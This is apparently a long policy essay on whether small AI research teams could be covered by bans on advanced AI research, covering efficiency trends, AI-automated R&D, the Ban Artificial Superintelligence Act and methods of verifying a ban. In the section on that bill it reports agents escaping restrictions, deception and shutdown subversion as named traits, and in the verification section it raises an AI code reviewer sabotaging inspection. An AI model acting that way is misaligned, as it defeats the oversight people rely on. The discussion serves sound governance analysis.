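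| Estimate | What it covers | g | Time for a tenfold fall | Time from 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 5.1 years | 26 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 | 3.1 years | 16 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 years | 10 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in early 2026 | 10 | 1 year | 5 years |
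| MIRI | All training, forecast for 2026 | 20 | 9 months | 4 years |

Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, especially for the later phases of training, and benchmarks become too easy to track progress for long. Ho also reports a criticism that his own 2024 study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

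The studies also measure different things. Ho notes that a g of 10, meaning a tenfold gain each year, implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, and their designs don't differ enough to explain that. He thinks better training data explains much of it. Patel and Han also found that data mattered more at small scale, where it improved efficiency 12-fold, while better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They suspect that data matters less for large models, and that the main achievement of research on models was making very large training runs possible. If data is as important as these results suggest, a rule that covered only network designs and training procedures would miss much of the progress.

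The highest figures are for developers who are catching up, which can take much less computing than leading. For example, DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the computing. That saving was possible only because someone had already trained the original.

The formula also assumes that g stays constant as the requirement falls. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that improvements save less computing on small models than on large ones, the requirement would fall most slowly at the end, from a company's cluster to a machine that three people can rent. The shortest times in the last column are therefore probably too short. Even so, a g of 3 or more is enough to support the critics who expect a rule with a fixed danger level to cover more and more people.

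### Why the frontier moves too

The large developers also use better methods, and they keep buying more computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If everyone has the same methods, a team with a constant budget falls further behind each year. Cheaper computing helps a little, but at the 1.3-fold yearly improvement in Barnett's study, the gap in compute still grows almost fourfold a year.

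With $1,400 to spend, the same team would reach today's frontier in about eight and a half years if g is 3, or four and a half if g is 10, allowing for falling computing prices. In the second case, the largest runs would by then use about 1,400 times as much compute as today's if they kept growing at the same rate, so the team would still be far behind the new leaders.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the danger. Small teams will eventually reach any fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. But a small team that relies on ordinary progress is unlikely to build the most capable system in the world.

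Secrecy may slow down developers who are trying to catch up with frontier companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up and assumes that improvements in efficiency are available to everyone. It acknowledges that frontier companies can keep data and methods to themselves, which could make progress much slower for everyone else. In its model, the developers with small budgets still catch up in the long run, as long as some progress remains public.

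### Building on someone else's model

A team that starts from a finished model avoids most of these costs. *The Closing Window* notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

Using a model through a company's service is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. The paper attributes about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

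Being able to start from an existing model matters more because some important advances don't require a new round of pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that if progress came increasingly from such techniques, governments would have to deal with many more frontier developers using more varied approaches.

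So far, this has mostly helped small teams follow the leading companies, because those companies can apply the same techniques to their own, better models. But a small team with an open model can now run experiments that would once have required a large company's budget. If the three researchers had discovered a better way to teach a finished model to reason, they could have tested it on an open model at most a few months behind the frontier, without first training a large model themselves.

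### When AI does the research

All these comparisons count people, but AI systems now do some of the work. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led, under human supervision, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is better evidence of rapid change than of the exact share.

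METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for eleven weeks before it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

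Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers. That suggests the company has methods worth hiding, and that developers behind it don't automatically get every improvement.

People still direct most of the research. Staff told METR that progress came mainly from researchers working with AI assistance, and less from AI working alone. In informal polls, they estimated that AI sped up their work by as much as 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Other estimates are closer to two times. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and calculated that each researcher's total output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

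METR has also run a small experiment that doesn't depend on a company's own figures. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for further training a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The comparison is between two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. The experiment was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure.

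If output doubled, three people could do the work of six. This would matter little for inventing methods, which has often taken fewer than six people. Only a much larger gain would noticeably reduce the number of people needed to build a frontier model. If the 12-fold figure held for a whole project, a model that once took 168 contributors would take 14, the size of a small team.

AI can replace labour much more easily than it can replace experiments. Fourteen people with excellent AI assistants would still need about 70 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP, plus the computing for the assistants. Adding more AI researchers may also bring diminishing returns. Phil Trammell argues, in a report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results could hold back even millions of them.

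Small teams may not get the best assistants either. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's recent acceleration came from models it had not released. A large developer can therefore use each new model in its own research before competitors can buy access to it. If the advantage from such models keeps growing, automation could widen the gap between large developers and everyone else, even as it lets small teams do more.

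### One researcher and an unreleased model

Sometimes a small team does get early access. In November 2026 a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture implies that when data has no special structure, a quantum computer can't answer questions about it with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs, at least for most inputs.

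One researcher, David Turturean, built the system that found the proof, gave it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). He had recently finished his studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). AI models also wrote the first draft of the paper and a version of the proof that the program Lean could check step by step. Three months earlier, four researchers at Stanford had proved a special case.

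Turturean could work alone because Anthropic, a company with thousands of staff and enormous data centres, had built the model he used. He also depended on Anthropic's timetable. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that the start-up did not reveal the result until the model was close to release. Anthropic could presumably have refused him access, but it could not have stopped him from running an open model on his own machine.

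The result was also in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof without a large experiment. Some AI research is almost as easy to check. A method that performs the same calculation more efficiently, as a quarter of Barnett's innovations more or less did, needs little more than a proof that the answers match and a speed test. But nobody has an equivalent of Lean for new network designs or training procedures. Even if an AI system suggested a hundred such procedures to the three researchers in an afternoon, they would still have to train models to find out which worked.

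## Whether a law can define the research it forbids

Under a bill before the US Congress, three researchers who let an AI system choose and run their training experiments overnight might be committing a crime, depending on what a few words in the bill mean. A ban on research has to describe the forbidden work clearly enough that researchers can recognise it beforehand, which lawyers call fair notice. Small teams need this more than large companies do, because a team of three has no legal department to consult.

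Drafters can take little from the field's existing vocabulary. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* finds that terms such as "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" often lack clear distinctions, and that people use them interchangeably. Drafters therefore have to write their own definitions, which they can do in five main ways.

### Five ways to write a ban

| The rule forbids | What a researcher can know in advance | What it wrongly catches | What it misses | How fast it dates |
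|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed methods | Nearly everything, if the list is precise | Harmless uses of a listed method | Any method that nobody has listed | Quickly, as people find substitutes |
| Work with a certain purpose | Their own aim, but not how an official will read it | Modest work that someone described ambitiously | General advances by people with a narrow aim | Slowly |
| An outcome or capability | Little until the system exists, unless the rule names a test | Useful systems that have the ability | Abilities that nobody has tested for | Slowly for an outcome, quickly for a named test |
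| Work above a measured input, such as compute | Almost everything | Large but harmless projects | Small projects with better methods | Quickly, as methods improve |
| Everything except approved methods | Almost everything | Every harmless new method | Dangerous uses of approved methods | Immediately, because each new idea needs a decision |

On 16 October 2026 China proposed a rule of the first kind, which would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and gives open-source exports simpler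 licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Three researchers in Shanghai could compare their procedure with 23 entries and usually tell whether the rule covered it. If somebody had already published the same procedure, they would be exempt. If theirs was new and matched an entry, they would have to ask whether posting it online counted as an export. The exemption for published methods makes the rule much easier to follow, but it also leaves those methods unrestricted. That may suit China, whose commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable. The same exemption would defeat the purpose of MIRI's Article VIII, under which nobody could publish or teach a prohibited method.

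Neither a list of forbidden methods nor a list of permitted ones can include a method that has not been invented. The transformer, for example, was published in 2017, so nobody could have put it on either list in 2016. A list of forbidden methods would have let its inventors go ahead without telling anyone, while a list of permitted methods would have required them to get approval without evidence of the idea's importance, because the experiments that provided the evidence would have been illegal until then. MIRI proposes its whitelist for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, where a developer has usually settled on a method. Applying a whitelist to small experiments would effectively ban research into new methods, since such research consists of trying things that are not on the list.

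Rules based on a project's purpose seem fairer, since people generally know what they are trying to do, but AI methods carry over from one purpose to another. If the three had developed their procedure to read X-rays, a rule against pursuing more capable general-purpose AI would not cover them, even if every chatbot company adopted the procedure a month later. A drafter can close this gap by including work that *foreseeably* leads to such AI, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do in their definition of covered research. But the researchers then have to predict what an official will think they should have foreseen. People may also describe their work differently to avoid the rule. For example, a start-up that tells investors it is building human-level AI could tell the regulator it is improving office software.

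### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

The bill that might cover the overnight experiments is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It bans both an outcome and capabilities, and it sets a compute threshold.

Sanders's proposed ban would make it illegal for anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports two alternative definitions. A system would qualify if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

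The sponsors had already narrowed the first definition. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from earlier that month, included systems that only "match" human performance across a "broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a developer would have had to consider everything other people might do to a model after its release.

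Even the narrower wording does not specify which humans a system has to outperform. Current models already outscore most people on many written examinations, so a court that compared a system with an average adult could reach a different verdict from one that compared it with the best specialist in each field. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, sets a higher bar. According to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the petition describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This wording is less ambiguous, but a ban that used it might apply only once a system was already too capable to control.

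The second part of the bill applies earlier. It covers six "precursor" traits, the sponsors' name for features of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them name five, which are the capacity to:

- "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development"
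- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- give "uplift", or substantial help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The sixth trait is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, singles out as dangerous. If a system displayed any one of the traits, nobody could develop, possess or fund it, or deploy it even internally.

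The third part is a temporary pause on advanced AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with 10^25 or more operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. At the rental price used earlier, that much computing would cost about $14 million. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

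Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that some company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke the proposed law. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill is still in committee and has little chance of passing in this Congress, but a later bill may reuse its definitions. In November, Casar told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill.

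### Does it ban systems already in use?

Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories have already built. His main evidence is the sponsors' September statement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In it, they say that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of traits. Schlangen also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for any harm it had done, and that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

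The companies' own reports support his reading of the first trait. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of such a task from a general instruction, under human supervision, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It would be hard to deny that these systems automate some research.

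The sponsors might accept much of this. They believe that the laboratories have already gone too far, and Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The new department would supervise the removal of such capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect to find some in existing systems. The senator's office says companies are losing control, and cites more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The sponsors also note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay work if their safeguards fell behind their models, and argue that none has done much to keep the promise.

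The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who support the bill, though the engineer spoke only for himself. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

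Schlangen's point does not by itself show that the bill is badly drafted, because a law may deliberately forbid something that already exists. A more serious problem is that the sponsors describe the bill's reach in different ways. Casar said it would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs. Yet a model that can run experiments for a chatbot company can probably run them for a drug company too, and a ban on possessing it would apply to both companies.

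The ban on possession could also soon cover many more people. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If today's best private models have a forbidden trait, anyone who downloads an open model a few months later may possess one that has it too.

### What counts as automating research

According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Schlangen notes that the bill uses this term only once and doesn't define it. CityNews found that AI companies don't agree on a definition either. Some use the term whenever AI helps improve a model, and others only when AI improves a model fully autonomously.

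John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told CityNews that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation", and notes that people often reserve "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which no human intervention is needed. The bill's first trait is much closer to the broader term, although Casar describes the narrower one.

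"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply. Anthropic has written a more exact test for its own safety policy, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises. The company will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" when two things hold:

1. Its models' capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
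2. The cause is plausibly AI's contribution, and not extra computing or other resources.

A legislator could copy this definition into a statute, but people who know the subject well can still disagree about whether Anthropic meets it. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently" do so, while Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from METR's report that it already had. The threshold of two falls within METR's range of uncertainty.

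### Three researchers and an overnight program

Suppose the three researchers write a program of a few hundred lines that uses an open model. Each evening, the program prompts the model for variations on their training procedure, tests the most promising ones on their eight chips, and uses the results to plan more runs. In the morning, the researchers read a summary and choose a direction for the next night.

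The pause would probably not affect them, because their week of computing is about 7,000 times too small to count as training an advanced system. But if the open model took more than 10^25 operations to train, they would need to know whether building on it counts as developing it.

The ban on precursor traits, as Schlangen describes it, depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much computing power its owner has. Whether the ban covers the program depends on how the text is read. The program clearly automates part of the team's research, because it does work that one of the three used to do, but people still choose the direction, so it doesn't automate the whole process. If the test is whether the program greatly accelerates research, the team would have to know how fast they would have worked without it. They would also have to know whether the "process" is their own project or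 the whole field, since a tool could triple the pace of three people without measurably affecting AI research worldwide.

It is also unclear what the "system" is. If it is the open model, everyone else who downloaded the same weights possesses a forbidden system, including people who use it to answer email. If it is the model together with the program, the researchers created a forbidden system in an afternoon, and a university that knowingly paid for their machine may have funded it.

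Even some older tools count as automated research in the ordinary sense of the words. Many researchers, for example, use a simple program that tries a few hundred settings one after another, without a language model. A judge would probably decide that such a program couldn't lead to superintelligence and isn't what Congress had in mind. But that reasoning depends on knowing what does lead to superintelligence, which experts dispute.

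Since the three have no employer, they would count as unaffiliated individuals and could face prison for a reckless violation. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This standard protects people who had no idea their work might be illegal, but it gives less protection to anyone who follows the news, because the sponsors have announced that existing models can automate research. A prosecutor might choose not to charge three people with a rented machine, but the team would be depending on that choice.

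### Naming the danger or its warning signs

A ban on superintelligence is easy to explain to voters because it names the outcome its supporters fear. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks such a ban.

One lawyer who supports a ban on human-level AI has argued to fellow campaigners that defining the banned AI by its outcome will not work. If a law forbids AI that could wipe out humanity, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late, and every developer will deny that its system fits the description. Companies already exploit the edges of legal definitions to reduce their taxes. A partly avoided tax still raises money, but a ban on a catastrophic technology may fail if companies avoid most of it. The lawyer therefore wants campaigners to name the measurable thresholds and precursor capabilities that they would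 prohibit. International nuclear inspectors already plan their checks around measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Other campaigners answered that this asks too much of them, since people who wanted to ban assault rifles simply demanded a ban and left the wording to legislators. The lawyer agreed that a campaign need not be as precise as a statute, but thought that campaigners should be able to say what they would forbid when asked. For instance, those who want development to stop at the current level of capability have stated their aim more clearly than those who want to ban whatever might cause extinction.

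This seems right about campaigns, but somebody eventually has to write the statute. Sanders and Casar did roughly what the lawyer recommends by adding precursors to a ban on an outcome. The result is still vague, because most of their precursors also describe what a system might do, without saying how to measure it. "Modify its own functions" might cover only a system that rewrites its own code, or also a spam filter that retrains itself on its user's corrections. A precursor gives better notice than an outcome only if there is an agreed test for it.

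### Rules that people learn to get around

An exact measure can stop tracking a rule's purpose after the rule takes effect. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour. Guha and colleagues use a term from AI safety, calling this kind of mismatch between a rule's measure and its purpose regulation's own "alignment problem".

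Oates and Schwab studied an old example in *The Window Tax* (2015). From 1696, English governments taxed houses by their number of windows, which was easy to count from the street and rose with the owner's wealth. In the mid-eighteenth century the tax jumped at 10, 15 and 20 windows. The records that Oates and Schwab examined show houses clustering at 9, 14 and 19, because owners had bricked up windows or never built them. The tax therefore made the number of windows a worse proxy for wealth.

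The 1994 US ban on assault weapons followed a similar course. It covered certain guns by name, along with semi-automatic rifles that combined features such as a folding stock and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed some of the features and sold otherwise similar rifles. The same thing happened in 2022, when US export controls restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on one of its chips and sold the modified version there until the government rewrote the rule a year later.

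Companies could respond to a narrow ban on recursive self-improvement in the same way. If the law covered only AI research without human input, a company could have an employee approve each experiment with a click. The three researchers' morning meeting might be enough to exempt them. A law covering any AI contribution to research would be much harder to avoid, but it would apply to nearly everyone who writes AI software with a coding assistant. An intermediate rule could limit the share of research that AI leads, but it would depend on the company's own judgement of what counts as leading. Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from ratings by its own models, and a company that could be prosecuted for reaching 30% would have good reason to change the ratings.

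Frequent revision helps, as it did with the chips, but researchers have to learn each new version of the rules, and an emergency change of the kind MIRI proposes could take effect in the middle of an experiment.

### Clear rules and small teams

Of the five methods, a compute threshold and a precise list of techniques give researchers the clearest notice of what is forbidden. Before starting, a researcher can count the operations a project needs or compare a procedure with the list. Counting is harder when a project combines several models, but a team as small as three would rarely come near the threshold.

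A whitelist is just as clear, but that doesn't make it reasonable to forbid every untested idea. A rule based on the purpose of research gives acceptable notice if prosecutors must prove what the researchers intended, but poor notice if they only have to prove what was foreseeable. A rule based on a model's capabilities can be fair to someone who downloads a finished model, if an agency has tested it and published the result. It is less fair to the people who train the model, because they may not find out that it is illegal until they have created it.

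Researchers have almost no notice of what is forbidden under open-ended wording such as "could lead to" superintelligence. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company planning a training run of 10^25 operations knows that the pause applies. A team far below that level has only the list of traits to guide it, so the people least able to pay for legal advice face the vaguest part of the law. This would matter less if they only had to register or answer an official's questions. With a possible prison sentence of 20 years, many cautious researchers would abandon legal work, while reckless ones might proceed in the hope that the ambiguity would protect them. Whether American courts would enforce such a provision also depends on constitutional limits.

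Congress could keep the broad definition and still treat people more fairly. The new department could publish a list of systems it had found to have a forbidden trait, and prosecutors could charge only people who kept using a system after it was listed. The department could also rule on planned experiments when researchers asked, much as MIRI's Research Controls division would answer questions about its categories. Both procedures would let officials deal with new methods without leaving researchers to guess, but they would work only if the answers came quickly. A three-month wait for a ruling would be a small delay for a company preparing a large training run, but it might end a project that three people had expected to finish in a week.

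## Whether forbidden research could be detected

Even if governments agreed on a clear definition of forbidden research, they would have to find anyone who continued it and convince rival governments that they were not doing it themselves. In June 2026 Scher published a study of how countries that had signed a research ban could verify each other's compliance. Scher presents the study as early work, and some of its methods need a lot of engineering before they could be used.

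### Who might break the rule

The most capable violator Scher considers is a government running a secret project, perhaps in a data centre that other countries don't know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that such a government might spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on deceiving inspectors.

Inspectors know where to find an established organisation such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and it generally obeys the law, but its staff have all the skills and equipment that forbidden work requires. To detect such work, inspectors would need to see what happens inside the organisation.

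Academics and others with few resources might also continue banned research, possibly for ideological reasons. The three researchers with eight H100s would be in this group if they kept working on their training procedure after a ban.

Scher lists 28 methods of checking, in four groups:

| Aim | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
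| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans |
| Check how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what people use AI models for |
| Stop dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Limits on AI systems that can do AI research, better protection of algorithmic secrets |

Scher ordered the methods within each group by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, not by testing them. Five of the 28 methods collect no information. For example, national leaders could declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. He includes such steps because they would still give other countries some reassurance.

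### Tips from insiders

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. He would give them secure, anonymous ways to report and strong incentives to do so. He cites as a precedent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers that year, but it received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. An AI whistleblower office would need enough staff to pick out the useful tips.

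The SEC's way of paying whistleblowers would work better for reports on large companies than on small teams. It offers awards only in cases with penalties above $1 million and funds them from what violators pay. One person whose information substantially advanced an investigation received nothing at the time of the final order because the agency had not yet collected any money. Three researchers with a rented machine probably couldn't pay a penalty of that size, so the reward for reporting them would have to be a fixed sum from public funds.

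Scher and colleagues leave payments to informants out of their draft agreement because other countries might see the money as a bribe to betray one's own state. Article X instead protects informants from dismissal and prosecution, cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting, and offers asylum to them and their families. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also examines how to protect whistleblowers from a government that wants to silence them.

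Whistleblowers would badly need this protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and four of the 30 received death threats. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons, which is encouraging for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often insiders stay silent.

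At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and most of the cases involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees. A small team has few insiders. If each member independently has a probability p of reporting the project, the chance that at least one of n members does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person has a 2% chance of reporting the project, the probability of at least one tip is about 97% for a project with 168 people, the size of the shortest contributor list that Scher and colleagues counted. The probability is 6% for a team of three. The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. But three friends who share a conviction may well be less likely to report one another than colleagues in a large company.

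Tips can also come late. In the cases Beri and Baker studied, continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years.

### What intelligence agencies could find

Scher expects intelligence gathering, together with whistleblowers, to be the most effective way to find secret projects. Agencies could monitor the communications of organisations and people they already suspect, follow their payments for chips and recruitment, and talk to people close to the researchers. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START provide a precedent, since they let each country use its own satellites and other monitoring equipment and forbid the others from interfering.

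Finding projects that nobody suspects is harder. As a precedent, Scher points to the search for secret weapons of mass destruction, citing a 2004 British review. The British government ordered that review after nobody found such weapons in Iraq, so the precedent also shows the risk of false alarms. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than those weapons programmes were, because only its chips and data centres take up much physical space.

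Some violators would be easy to detect because they would publish their results. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific papers to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI agency could do the same. This would probably catch the three researchers if they posted their procedure online, but other people would have it by then.

A large secret programme would have to recruit some of the few people able to advance the frontier. *The Closing Window* suggests that other governments might notice if several of them disappeared from public view. It also points out that a country keeping the agreement may still refuse to let inspectors into its classified research programmes, even if none of them works on AI, which would leave its rivals suspicious.

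Under the draft agreement, a government that had credible evidence against another could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Each country would have to accept up to 20 a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request similar inspections, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested one.

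### Reviewing code and training runs

Declared organisations would accept monitoring as a condition of continuing their permitted work. Scher proposes that an AI system read all their research code, and perhaps their experiment logs and documents. The system would report only signs of a violation, such as an unfamiliar training algorithm, so inspectors would not need to see the rest of a company's secrets. The precedents are programs that check code for errors and security flaws, including recent AI tools such as Claude Code Review and Cursor Bugbot.

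Developers use those tools on their own code, and one who ignores a warning mainly harms their own product. Treaty inspectors may not trust the company whose code is being reviewed, so they would need proof that the reviewing system had checked every relevant piece of code and that nobody had tricked it. They would also have to trust the system not to sabotage the inspection, a concern Scher raises.

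Scher also wants inspectors to review training runs on monitored chips. The developer would submit the code, and inspectors, probably with automated help, would check that every method was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. In the draft agreement, this check would apply to runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher gives a precedent for most of his detection methods, but none for this one.

The review might catch a discovery long after someone made it. If the three researchers secretly passed their procedure to a large company, inspectors could recognise it as new when the company tried to use it. That risk would leave the company little reason to pay for the procedure, which weakens the commercial motive for forbidden research even when nobody detects the research itself.

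Other checks on chips use signs such as power use to detect forbidden activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI training from other work in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate deception. Detecting that a machine is testing a forbidden idea is also much harder than detecting that it is training a model.

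### Interviews and employment records

Article IX of the draft agreement sets out how governments would verify the research ban. Each country would appoint an agency to get to know researchers in related fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for people who made a forbidden discovery by accident. If the three researchers had been working on X-rays and only later realised that their procedure improved chatbots, they could report it there.

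The Research Controls division, which would interpret the ban, would also develop ways for countries to check on one another. The draft suggests:

- interviews, conducted by the United States and China, with people who used to do restricted research or who work in related areas, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country present
- monitoring of the same people's employment
- resident auditors at selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories

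The *If Anyone Builds It* draft goes further and would also monitor the researchers' whereabouts.

Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at a facility, as a precedent for interviews. Scher and colleagues' precedent for employment monitoring is a centre founded in 1994 that helped former Soviet weapons scientists find peaceful work. The centre's example suggests that governments might offer researchers new jobs as well as watch them. A job offer would probably work better on people who did forbidden research for a living than on those who did it out of conviction.

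An interview programme for AI researchers would mostly involve people nobody suspects of anything, whereas inspectors who interview staff at a chemical plant already have a site and its records to ask about.

### Why screening everyone produces false alarms

Suppose that 30,000 researchers have the skills to do forbidden work, in line with Scher's estimate of tens of thousands, and that 100 of them are doing it. Inspectors interview everyone, using a test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of innocent people. The result is:

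- violators flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- innocent people flagged: 29,900 × 0.05 = 1,495
- share of flagged people who are violators: 90 ÷ 1,585 ≈ 6%

About 94% of the people who failed the test would be innocent, because innocent researchers outnumber violators 299 to one. For half the people who failed to be guilty, inspectors would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.3% without missing more violators.

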